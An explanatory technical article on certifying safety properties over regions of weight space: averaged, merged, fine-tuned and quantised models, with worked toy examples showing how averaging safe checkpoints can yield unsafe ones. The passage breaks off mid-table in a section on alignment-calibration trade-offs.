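# Certifying safety properties over regions of weight space rather than single checkpoints

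## What is a region of weight space, and what would it mean to certify one?

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. A safety audit normally examines one such list. The auditors load the weights, run the model on test inputs and report what they found. A region certificate guarantees that every model in a stated set of weight lists meets a stated safety requirement, including models that nobody has built yet. This is useful because weights usually change, and each change produces a list that the auditors never saw. Developers average and merge several versions of a model before release. Users then fine-tune the result (train it a little further on their own data), merge it with other models, or quantise it (store each weight with fewer digits).

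### A model with two weights

A network's $p$ weights form a vector, $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_p)$. Weight space is the set of all such vectors, and a checkpoint, one saved set of weights, is a single point in it. Real models have too many weights for us to draw this space. For example, the "7B" model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, has 8.999 billion. However, two weights are enough to show most of the geometry.

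A simple example is a filter that receives two scores for each request, $x_1$ for how dangerous the subject is and $x_2$ for how much practical detail the user wants. It computes $f_\theta(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and refuses when the result is 1 or more. To be safe, it must refuse every request whose scores both lie between 1 and 2. If the weights are positive, the request with the lowest result in that range is $x = (1, 1)$, so a model is safe exactly when $\theta_1 + \theta_2 \ge 1$. On a graph with $\theta_1$ on the horizontal axis and $\theta_2$ on the vertical axis, the safe models are those on or above the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Checkpoints A at (1.0, 0.4) and B at (0.4, 1.0) are both safe, since each has weights that sum to 1.4.

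A region is any set of points on that sheet. Four shapes matter most, and their formulas are the same for two weights or nine billion. $\theta^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th checkpoint and $\theta_j$ is the $j$-th weight.

| Region | Formula | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | $\{(1-t)\,\theta^{(1)} + t\,\theta^{(2)} : 0 \le t \le 1\}$ | Every blend of two checkpoints |
| Convex hull | $\{\sum_i \lambda_i \theta^{(i)} : \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\}$ | Every weighted average of $K$ checkpoints |
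| Box | $\{\theta : \ell_j \le \theta_j \le u_j \text{ for every } j\}$ | Every model whose weights each stay within their own limits |
| Ball | $\{\theta : \lVert \theta - \theta^{(0)} \rVert_2 \le r\}$ | Every model within straight-line distance $r$ of a checkpoint |

The segment from A to B runs parallel to the safety line. The weights of every model on it sum to 1.4, so all of these models are safe. The smallest box that contains A and B is the square in which each weight lies between 0.4 and 1.0. The weights at its lower left corner, (0.4, 0.4), sum to only 0.8, so that model lets the hardest request through. A region can therefore be safe while a larger region around the same two checkpoints is not. A ball around A stays safe up to a radius of about 0.28, where it touches the line.

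The difference between a convex hull and a box grows with the number of weights. The convex hull of $K$ checkpoints has at most $K - 1$ dimensions, however large the model, while a box normally has $p$ dimensions, one for each weight, and $2^p$ corners. If every weight may move by up to $\varepsilon$, the corners lie $\varepsilon\sqrt{p}$ from the centre, which for nine billion weights is roughly 95,000 times $\varepsilon$. A box that allows only a small change to each weight therefore contains models far from its centre.

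### Averages, merges and task vectors

The simplest way to reach a new point in weight space is to average several checkpoints weight by weight. The base model released with the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints of its training run, with later ones counting for more. For *Limite 1B* (2026), the developers started three training runs from one checkpoint, with different data orders and learning-rate settings, and averaged the three results equally. They released this average alongside their base checkpoint. Apart from rounding, both averages lie in the convex hull of the checkpoints they combine.

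Merging, the broader term, means combining the weights of several models into one without further training. *Command A* (2025), from the AI company Cohere, writes it as $\theta_{\text{merged}} = f(\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(K)})$, where $f$ can be any merging rule. Merging lets separate teams train experts in different skills and combine them at the end. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models, whereas an ensemble has to run them all. The original models normally descend from one base model, and *Model Merging* (2026) requires this. The rule $f$ need not be an average. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) merges three experts for a company's in-house model with SLERP, which follows an arc between two models and so can leave the straight segment between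 them.

Mixing coefficients, written $\lambda_i$, set how much each model contributes. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on small models for finance and the Thai language, has the standard form:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta^{(i)} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta^{(i)} - \theta_{\text{base}}), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The two expressions agree because the coefficients sum to one. If none of them is negative, the merge lies in the convex hull. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) gives each of five specialist models a coefficient of 0.2, as an ordinary average would, but it also deletes a random share of each specialist's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. This scaling can move the result outside the hull.

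The differences in that formula are called task vectors. A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of its base, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$. The term comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which edits a model by computing $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$. Starting from the base, $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and values between 0 and 1 give points on the segment between the two. A larger $\lambda$ goes past the fine-tuned model, and a negative one moves the model away from the task. If A and B in the toy example both came from a base at (0.4, 0.4) that had not yet learned to refuse, their task vectors are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6). Adding half of each to the base gives (0.7, 0.7), halfway between A and B, but adding both in full gives (1.0, 1.0), which is outside the convex hull of the base, A and B.

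Some developers do this on purpose. The *K2-Horizon* team merged part of its largest model with a rule called RAM, which merges each weight separately. If several experts changed a weight, RAM averages their changes; if only one expert did, RAM keeps that change at full strength. On the toy models it gives (1.0, 1.0) again. The result can fall outside the convex hull but stays inside the smallest box containing the base and the experts, because each merged weight is an average of values that some of those models already have. The team merged the attention layers by another method, which rotates whole matrices and does not guarantee that the result stays inside the box. An auditor therefore needs to know how a model was merged before choosing which region to certify.

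### How common merged and modified models are

*K2-Horizon* shows how many such steps one release can contain. For five of the six models, the team averaged the final checkpoints of the first training stage instead of gradually lowering the learning rate. It then trained five experts from the 375-billion-parameter model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged them in a few minutes. More fine-tuning followed. For the smallest model, the team used a task-arithmetic merge. The team checked the models for safety at the end of this process and also published 23 quantised builds.

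Similarly, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's engineers began alignment training from a weighted average of about twenty checkpoints, covering the last 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of training. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how outside developers then fine-tuned the finished model on Welsh legislation, British cultural material and other data. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) also started from a released model, in this case a Qwen model. Its developers averaged two parent checkpoints in 32-bit arithmetic, then converted the result back to the parents' number format. Rounding of that kind can leave the stored model slightly off the line segment between its parents, so a certificate for the exact segment would need some margin around it.

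*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merged checkpoints, found none that was better in every respect, and kept a single unmerged one.

Merging is less common than other kinds of modification on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models there and found merges considerably rarer than fine-tunes and other derivatives. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used a July 2025 snapshot and counted 22,928 recorded parent-to-child links from text-generating models for fine-tuning, 11,594 for merging and 10,487 for quantisation. A merge has several parents, so the merging figure overstates the number of merged models. Merges make up an even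 smaller share of downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, estimated that models labelled as merges accounted for 1.3% of downloads in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2023, while quantised models accounted for 12.2%.

Labels of this sort probably miss merges inside a developer's own training process, such as NVIDIA's. Even so, fine-tuning and quantisation look like the larger source of unaudited weights. Boxes and balls around one checkpoint suit these changes better than convex hulls do. For instance, rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value moves it by at most half the gap between neighbouring values, so the rounded weights lie in a box around the original ones. There are also too many of these models to audit one by one. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new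 ones a day through the first seven months of 2026.

### What a safe model has to do

A certificate also needs a specification, the precise statement of what a safe model must do, on which inputs, and how often. A formal specification constrains the output on a whole set of inputs:

$$\text{for every } x \in X: \quad f_\theta(x) \in S.$$

For the toy filter's safety property, $X$ is the set of requests with both scores between 1 and 2, and $S$ is the set of outputs of 1 or more. $X$ is infinite, but we can still determine mathematically whether a given model satisfies the property.

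A behavioural specification sets a required rate for some behaviour on a set of prompts. For example, the model must refuse at least 99% of 1,000 harmful requests. People usually test language models this way because nobody has a formula for the set of all harmful requests or for what counts as a refusal. The result depends on the prompts, the settings used to generate the answers, and the grader.

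A failure rate on a fixed list of prompts also tells us less than a rate on all the prompts that users might send. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, write a specification as a penalty $\phi$ whose average over the whole distribution of inputs must not exceed a threshold $\delta$. In their experiments the penalty is one minus accuracy. Because they can only measure it on a finite sample, they add a correction from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a single fixed model and a penalty between 0 and 1, a sample of $N$ inputs needs a margin of $\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)/(2N)}$ for confidence $1 - \beta$. With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If a model fails on 1% of the sample, we can then say with 95% confidence that its true failure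 rate is at most about 4.9%, provided the prompts are independent draws from the distribution that matters.

### Every model, most models, or the average

Let $\Phi(\theta)$ be the specification score of the model with weights $\theta$. Lower scores are better, and $\delta$ is the highest score that counts as safe. For a behavioural specification, $\Phi$ can be the failure rate. Calling a region $R$ "safe" could mean any of three things.

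Every model in the region is safe:

$$\text{for every } \theta \in R: \quad \Phi(\theta) \le \delta.$$

Most models in the region are safe, where $\mu$ is some way of drawing models from $R$ at random and $\eta$ is the share allowed to fail:

$$\Pr_{\theta \sim \mu}\big[\Phi(\theta) \le \delta\big] \ge 1 - \eta.$$

The average score over the region is safe:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\big[\Phi(\theta)\big] \le \delta.$$

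If we draw models uniformly from the square around A and B, about 94% are safe, and the average output on the hardest request is 1.4, above the required 1. But the model at the corner (0.4, 0.4) fails, along with a small triangle of models next to it. The claims about most models and about the average are therefore true of this square, while the claim about every model is false.

Only a claim about every model in the region holds up against an adversary who picks the model, because the adversary will pick the worst one. If the average failure rate over a region is 1%, up to a tenth of the models in it could still fail 10% of the time. The averaged model is a single point in the region, and it can do better or worse than the average of the models' scores.

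Even a well-meaning developer does not choose a merged model at random. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* ran a grid search over merging settings and kept the best performer, and a search for capability is not guaranteed to avoid the unsafe part of a region. A claim about most models in a region therefore suits random disturbances, such as hardware noise, much better than it suits a developer's choice. A region certificate should cover every model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define their locally invariant domains this way, as connected regions around a trained model in which every model provably meets the specification. Their definition still averages over inputs, so each model in the region may fail on some inputs, and different models may fail on different ones.

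Even the strongest claim applies only inside $R$. Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them until they lie outside $R$, and the certificate then no longer applies.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that takes a region and a specification and either confirms that the region is safe or declines to. It is sound if it never declares an unsafe model or region safe, and complete if it confirms every safe one. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since one that declines everything is sound.

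A more realistic verifier for the toy example might handle only boxes. To check the segment from A to B, it checks the smallest box around the segment, finds the bad corner and does not certify the segment. The verifier is not complete, because the segment is safe. It is still sound, because whenever a box passes, everything inside it passes too. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues make the same trade-off. They compute a guaranteed upper bound on the penalty over a box, so the region they obtain may be smaller than the largest safe one.

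Random testing can make the opposite error by declaring an unsafe region safe. If a tester draws twenty models at random from the square, all twenty will be safe about 32% of the time, and the tester would then be wrong to declare the whole square safe. A larger sample makes this mistake less likely, but no finite random sample makes the test sound for the claim that every model in the square is safe.

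At the other extreme, a region containing only the audited checkpoint passes whenever the checkpoint does. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that such a region is valid but allows no updates, so they look for the largest region they can certify.

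## If two models are safe, must every average of them be safe?

No. Two models can give the same output on every input while their average gives a different one. The smallest example has two weights, one applied after the other:

$$f(x) = w_2\, w_1\, x.$$

The checkpoint (1, 1) computes $x$, and so does (−1, −1), because the minus signs cancel. Suppose a model is safe if $f(1) \ge 0.5$. Both checkpoints output 1 at $x = 1$, so both are safe. The model a fraction $t$ of the way from the first to the second has both weights equal to $1 - 2t$ and computes $(1-2t)^2 x$. At $x = 1$ this is below 0.5 for $t$ between about 0.146 and 0.854, so about 71% of the segment is unsafe. At the midpoint both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input.

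In this model, the two weights multiply each other. The safe models are those with $w_1 w_2 \ge 0.5$, and they form two separate pieces, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. A straight line from one piece to the other crosses the unsafe gap between them, so some weighted averages of two safe models are unsafe. The earlier toy filter didn't have this problem because each of its weights multiplied an input.

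*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) uses the same network, with the loss $(1 - w_1 w_2)^2$, as its minimal example of a loss barrier. The paper states that a good average is "impossible to guarantee" for the non-convex losses of modern networks.

In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a broad class of networks trained on squared error and any number $b$, there are two perfect solutions with a point on the straight line between them whose loss exceeds $b$. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both compute $x$, but their midpoint, (50.5, 0.505), computes about $25.5x$. A curve of perfect solutions also joins these two checkpoints, so the high loss comes from taking the straight path between them. Zhao and colleagues also show that the loss stays bounded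 if the weights are bounded, although a model with bounded loss can still be unsafe.

### Swapped hidden units

Flipping two signs may look like a trick that no real network would play. Most networks pass their intermediate values through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and flipping signs on both sides of a ReLU usually changes the output. However, the order of the hidden units (the intermediate values in a layer) is arbitrary, and that is enough to bring the problem back. Take a network with two hidden units:

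$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 x).$$

In model A, one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative inputs. Model B has the same two units in the opposite order.

| Model | $u_1$ | $v_1$ | $u_2$ | $v_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | $x$ |
| A quarter of the way to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | $0.25x$ |
| Midpoint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
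| B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | $x$ |

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, the model at fraction $t$ again computes $(1-2t)^2 x$, and the same 71% of the segment fails. (This construction is our own.)

The general name for this is permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, derive it for any layer that applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. If $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the weights and biases that produce a hidden layer, $W_{\ell+1}$ is the next weight matrix, and $P$ is a matrix that reorders the units, then the replacement

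$$W_\ell' = P W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell' = P b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1} P^\top$$

leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orders. For a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units, that makes about $10^{3498}$ different points in weight space with identical behaviour. Which of them a training run reaches depends on its random seed. If the fifth unit responds to questions about explosives in one model and to French text in the other, the fifth unit of the average may do neither job well. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that the line between two reordered copies of a single trained network tends to meet a high loss barrier.

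Reordering one model's units to match the other's before averaging often lowers the barrier a great deal, but it can't always remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues, who give three algorithms for this reordering, also give a counterexample. It is a network with two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, which must label a point in a square as positive when $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$. One set of weights handles $x_2$ in the first layer and $x_1$ in the second, another does the reverse, and both label every point correctly. All four possible reorderings leave a barrier on the line between them. We calculate that the midpoint without reordering outputs −1 everywhere, so it labels every point negative. If a positive label meant refusing a request, the average of two models that refuse exactly the right requests would refuse none.

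Safety is harder to establish for averages of three or more models. Sharma and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for alignment concerns pairs, and does not show that a single reordering of each model would make a whole set safe to average. An auditor who found every average of two models safe, in a set of three, would still not know whether averages of all three are safe.

Averages can fail because of permutation symmetry, but many don't. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that widening networks steadily improved their merged versions until these matched the originals, without reordering any units. Models fine-tuned from the same base also start with their units in the same order, which probably helps. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) concludes that why averaging weights works as well as it does is still unclear.

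### Averaging the factors of a product

A problem similar to the two-weight example arises in everyday fine-tuning. LoRA adapts a large model by training only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adding their product $BA$ to a weight matrix that stays fixed. A developer with several LoRA fine-tunes can average the products or average the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, but the results differ. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) proves a lower bound on the discrepancy, which comes from cross terms such as $B_1 A_2$ that multiply one model's $B$ by another's $A$. According to *FedPA-LoRA* (2026), rotating the factors to align them before averaging leaves each product unchanged, but multiplying the averaged factors still generally doesn't give the average of the products.

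Suppose each factor matrix is a single number. The factor pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both add 1 to the original weight, because the product of each pair is 1. Averaging the factors separately gives (0, 0), which adds 0. A certificate for the convex hull of the full weight matrices would not cover this merge, because the merged matrix lies outside that hull.

Developers also sometimes break the assumption that each model has a single mixing coefficient. *AlphaWiSE* (Jain, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate coefficient for each of 499 blocks of weights, so the merged model generally lies off the segment between its two parents. In the two-weight example, taking $w_1$ from one parent and $w_2$ from the other gives (1, −1), which computes $-x$.

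### When checking the corners is enough

There is an important case in which the answer is yes. It needs two conditions:

1. For each input, the output is linear in the weights that vary (a constant term is allowed).
2. The specification is a set of linear constraints on the output.

The usual way to meet the first condition is to vary only the last layer. The rest of the network turns an input $x$ into fixed features $h(x)$, and the output is $f_\theta(x) = W h(x) + b$, where $\theta$ now stands for only $W$ and $b$. The second condition means that for every $x$ in the set $X$ there is a matrix $C_x$ and a vector $d_x$ with $C_x f_\theta(x) \le d_x$.

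The proof takes one line. Let $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta^{(i)}$ be any point in the convex hull of checkpoints that all meet the specification. Then for every $x$ in $X$,

$$C_x f_\theta(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, C_x f_{\theta^{(i)}}(x) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, d_x = d_x.$$

The equality holds by linearity and because the coefficients sum to one, and the inequality holds because no coefficient is negative. The set of safe models is therefore convex, so if every corner of the hull is safe, everything inside it is too. This is standard convex geometry, but the application to region certificates is our own derivation. It works even when $X$ is infinite, as long as each corner has been proved safe on all of $X$.

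Linear constraints can express many useful specifications. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) change a network's weights until it provably meets a specification. They point out that requiring one class to score higher than every other is a set of linear constraints, as is setting upper and lower limits on an output. Their specifications can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every image on the line from a clear picture to a foggy one. When the final layer is linear and only that layer may change, the repair becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Repairing an earlier layer of an ordinary network is far harder, as is exact verification when that layer's weights vary.

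Some natural safety requirements do not meet the second condition. Suppose a model scores three responses to a dangerous request (refusing, redirecting the user to help, and complying) and chooses the one with the highest score. Refusing and redirecting are both acceptable.

| Model | Refuse | Redirect | Comply | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | Refuse |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | Redirect |
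| Average of A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Comply |

The average of two safe models can be unsafe, even if they differ only in the last layer. When the safety property is "refuse or redirect", the acceptable outputs form two sets whose union is not convex, so an average of two acceptable outputs can fall outside both sets. The auditor can restore the guarantee by requiring the models at every corner of the hull to choose the same acceptable response to a given request. This is stricter than safety requires, so the check will reject some safe hulls.

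The first condition fails if even one nonlinear function lies between the varying weights and the output. *WARP* (2026), a repair method for transformers (the type of network behind most language models), changes the layer just before the classifier. Only one activation function separates that layer from the final scores, but the method still has to use a linear approximation of a weight change's effect. The classifier itself would be simpler to repair, but with only a few classes it has too few weights to satisfy many constraints at once.

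Adilova and colleagues prove that in a deep linear network (one with no nonlinear functions), the loss is convex when a single layer varies and the others stay fixed. The argument can therefore be applied one layer at a time, but this only helps if the hybrid made by replacing that layer is also safe. Going from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) one weight at a time means passing through (1, −1) or (−1, 1), both of which compute $-x$.

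For language models, the argument extends to entire responses if only the output layer varies and the model always picks the highest-scoring token. If every corner picks the same first token, every model in the hull picks it too. All of them then face the same text at the next step, and the argument repeats until the response ends. A prompt to which all the corners respond identically therefore gets that same response throughout the hull. (This extension is our own, and it does not cover models that choose tokens at random.)

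However, *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) warns anyone writing code to average language models that many of them use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score the next token. Changing that matrix changes the features as well as the scores, so the output is not linear in the matrix. Adilova and colleagues found that in a small GPT-like model whose first and last layers shared weights, averaging only the last layer produced as large a barrier as averaging the whole network. The barrier from averaging only the last layer was less pronounced when the two layers did not share weights.

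### From single inputs to error rates

Auditors usually measure how often a model fails, and an error rate is not a linear constraint. We can still bound it by applying the result to one input at a time. (The bounds here are again our own derivation.) Suppose that only the last layer varies and that each input has one correct class. If every corner classifies an input correctly, then the correct class beats every other class at every corner, and so it does throughout the hull. A model in the hull can only fail on inputs that at least one corner gets wrong. Writing $E_i$ for the set of inputs that corner $i$ gets wrong,

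$$\mathrm{err}(\theta) \;\le\; \Pr\big(x \in E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_K\big) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{err}\big(\theta^{(i)}\big).$$

Three last layers with 2% error each therefore give at most 6% error anywhere in their hull.

An average can be that bad. Suppose each of the three corners misclassifies a separate 2% slice of the inputs. On each slice, the failing corner scores the correct class 3 points below the only other class, while the other two corners score it 1 point above. The equal average then scores the correct class a third of a point below the other on all three slices, so its error rate is 6%, three times that of each corner.

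The middle quantity in the formula is often much smaller than the sum, and it is easy to estimate. The auditor runs all the corners on the same test inputs and counts the inputs on which at least one corner fails. If the three corners fail on the same inputs, the bound stays at 2%. The difference matters most for large merges. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 58 versions of one image model as candidates for averaging. If each of those 58 corners had 2% error, the sum would be 116%, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

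This count also simplifies the statistics. "At least one corner fails on this input" is a single event, so one Hoeffding margin covers every model in the hull. If at least one corner fails on 6% of 1,000 independently drawn prompts, the margin of 3.9 percentage points gives 95% confidence that no model in the hull has a true error rate above 9.9%. The corners must be final before anyone draws the prompts.

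### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Models can also be combined in an output ensemble, which runs every model and averages their outputs. If the specification requires the output to stay in a convex set, an ensemble of safe models is always safe, because an average of points in a convex set is also in the set. This holds however the weights interact within each network. To use this guarantee for a merged model, we need to bound how far its output can stray from the ensemble's.

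When only a linear last layer varies, the two are identical. For other networks they are close if the checkpoints are close, as Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show with a short argument. Let $\bar\theta$ be the equal average of $M$ checkpoints and let $\Delta_m = \theta^{(m)} - \bar\theta$. Expanding each model's output around the average gives

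$$f_{\theta^{(m)}}(x) = f_{\bar\theta}(x) + \nabla f_{\bar\theta}(x)^\top \Delta_m + O\big(\lVert \Delta_m \rVert^2\big).$$

The differences $\Delta_m$ sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel when we average over the models, leaving a gap of order $\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance from any checkpoint to the average. Bringing the checkpoints ten times closer together makes the gap about a hundred times smaller. Ramé and colleagues found that the approximation also held in their experiments on image models trained in separate runs from a shared starting point, with fairly similar settings.

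Wortsman and colleagues give an exact formula for two checkpoints. With $\delta = \theta^{(2)} - \theta^{(1)}$, and $\theta_s$ for the point a fraction $s$ of the way along the segment, the ensemble's output minus the merged model's output at fraction $t$ is

$$\int_0^1 \delta^\top \nabla^2 f_{\theta_s}(x)\,\delta\;\, w_t(s)\, ds, \qquad w_t(s) = \min\{(1-t)s,\; t(1-s)\}.$$

The term $\delta^\top \nabla^2 f\,\delta$ measures how sharply the output curves along the segment, and the weights $w_t(s)$ integrate to $t(1-t)/2$. In the two-weight example, $\delta = (-2, -2)$ and the curvature is $8x$ everywhere, so the gap is $4t(1-t)x$. The ensemble outputs $x$, and subtracting the gap gives the averaged model's output, $(1-2t)^2 x$, so the second-order term accounts for the whole failure. For the much closer pair (1, 1) and (1.2, 1.2), the gap at the midpoint is only $0.01x$.

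The formula suggests a certificate. If the curvature term is at most $M$ in size for every input in $X$ and every point on the segment, then the gap is at most $M/8$. So if both parents meet a limit on the output with more than $M/8$ to spare, every model between them is safe. (This corollary is our own.) But $M is hard to find. The expansion shows that some constant exists near the average but does not give its value. Testing outputs at the checkpoints does not show how the network curves between them, and a ReLU network has kinks where the second derivative does not exist. A valid bound would need a proof about every model on the segment, which is what the certificate was supposed to provide.

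In experiments, the approximation weakens where the theory predicts it will. Wortsman and colleagues used it to estimate the difference in loss between merged models and ensembles for 21 pairs of image-model checkpoints. The estimates followed the true differences closely once the researchers excluded checkpoints trained with the highest learning rate, which had moved far from the starting point.

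Spot checks can also mislead. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) found in *BUMP* that blends of two aligned networks were often slightly more accurate than the nearer parent when the other parent contributed about a tenth, even though the barrier tends to peak near the midpoint. The two-weight model also passes its safety test at $t = 0.1$, where it outputs 0.64.

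## How do averaged and merged models behave in practice?

Developers keep averaging models because the results are often good, at least on the tests they run. Researchers usually measure this with the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in error on the straight line between two models. If $L(\theta)$ is a model's average loss on some test data, with lower values better, the barrier is

$$B = \max_{0 \le t \le 1} \Big[ L\big((1-t)\,\theta^{(1)} + t\,\theta^{(2)}\big) - (1-t)\,L(\theta^{(1)}) - t\,L(\theta^{(2)}) \Big].$$

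The two subtracted terms are the weighted average of the endpoints' losses, so $B$ measures how far a blend's loss can rise above that average. It is never negative, because the bracket equals zero at both endpoints. Two models are linearly mode connected if $B$ is close to zero, although papers differ on how close it must be. In the two-weight example, with loss $(1 - w_1 w_2)^2$, both checkpoints have zero loss and their midpoint has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1.

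### From curved paths to model soups

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues reported that a curve of low loss can join two separately trained image networks even when the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. Their methods look weaker today. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found a bug in Garipov's training script that limited its results to networks lying near each other. They also ran Draxler's method four times, and the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a trained network of that kind and about 2.3 for an untrained one. Tian's group's own algorithm, which moves one layer at a time and retrains briefly after each step, found a path between independently trained networks on which the training loss never exceeded 0.006. Low-loss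 curves therefore do exist, but they don't help with averaging two models, because the average lies on the straight line between them.

Averaging models works much better when they share part of their training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle and colleagues partly trained a network, copied it, and trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders. Averages of the two could be poor if the copies were made at the very start, but the error barrier between them disappeared if the copies were made slightly later. Fine-tuned versions of one base model share far more training, which is probably the main reason merging them works. For networks with no shared training, Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the barriers would mostly vanish once the hidden units were matched up. Ainsworth and colleagues then used this approach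 to remove the barrier between two wide image networks.

Wortsman and colleagues popularized weight averaging in 2022 with model soups. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, 72 times. The average of all the fine-tuned models scored 80.0% on the ImageNet benchmark, slightly below the best single model's 80.4%. A "greedy" soup, which adds models from best to worst and keeps each one only if it does not lower accuracy on held-out data, reached 81.0%. The same recipe took a much larger model to 90.94%, a record at the time. Because the greedy recipe discards any average that lowers held-out accuracy, its success doesn't show that every point in the convex hull is good. The recipe also selects for accuracy alone.

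### Recent measurements

Two models trained from the same checkpoint can still have a barrier between them. Jain and colleagues, who developed AlphaWiSE, also took measurements along the straight line between two of their models, which match sounds, images and text. Both models started from one checkpoint and went through seven further phases of training on new data, one with ordinary fine-tuning and the other with a penalty for changing weights that had mattered earlier.

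| Share of the ordinary fine-tune | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 3.66 | 4.99 | 2.88 | 1.09 |
| Correct top match, image to sound (%) | 40.7 | 41.9 | 40.9 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 42.3 | 40.4 |

The barrier here is about 4.0, several times the loss of either parent. Jain and colleagues found a barrier in 18 of the 21 scans that they ran along such lines. The second row does not simply follow the first. The blend with a 0.9 share has more than twice the loss of either parent, yet it finds the right sound more often than both. (The losses come from the last phase and the retrieval scores are averages over all seven, so the two rows are not perfectly comparable.)

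Language models can give smoother results. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, blended two versions of Qwen3-4B, an "instruct" model that answers quickly and a "thinking" model that reasons at length first. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 78.4% for the instruct model, 81.0% with a 0.3 share of the thinking model, 85.3% at 0.5, 89.9% at 0.7, and 88.2% for the thinking model. The proportion of answers that used the thinking mode changed much more abruptly, from none at 0.3 to 64% at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7, which someone who saw only the accuracy scores would not have guessed.

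Blending a second pair of models gave less regular results. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, an equal blend of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model scored 20%, the same as the Qwen model alone, but wrote about ten times as much text. Yang and colleagues attribute the good results to linear mode connectivity, but they infer this from the cosine similarity of the two models' weights, which is above 0.99 in every layer, and do not measure a barrier.

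### Why a flat loss does not show flat safety

A loss is an average over test data, and dangerous requests are usually a small part of that data. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a model that handles all of these badly has an error rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than one that handles them all well. That difference is too small to count as a barrier, even though the first model has lost all its safety. If the test data contain no dangerous requests, the loss may not change at all.

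This can happen to real models. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended base models, which are trained mainly to predict text, with their instruct versions, which are trained further to be helpful and safe. They wanted to reduce the overconfidence that this further training causes, and blending did so. They also tested the blends for safety, and the table gives their results for Gemma-3-12B. ToxiGen tests for toxicity (higher is safer), and WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge (lower is safer).

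| Share of the instruct model | General knowledge, MMLU-Pro (%) | Following instructions, IFEval (%) | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
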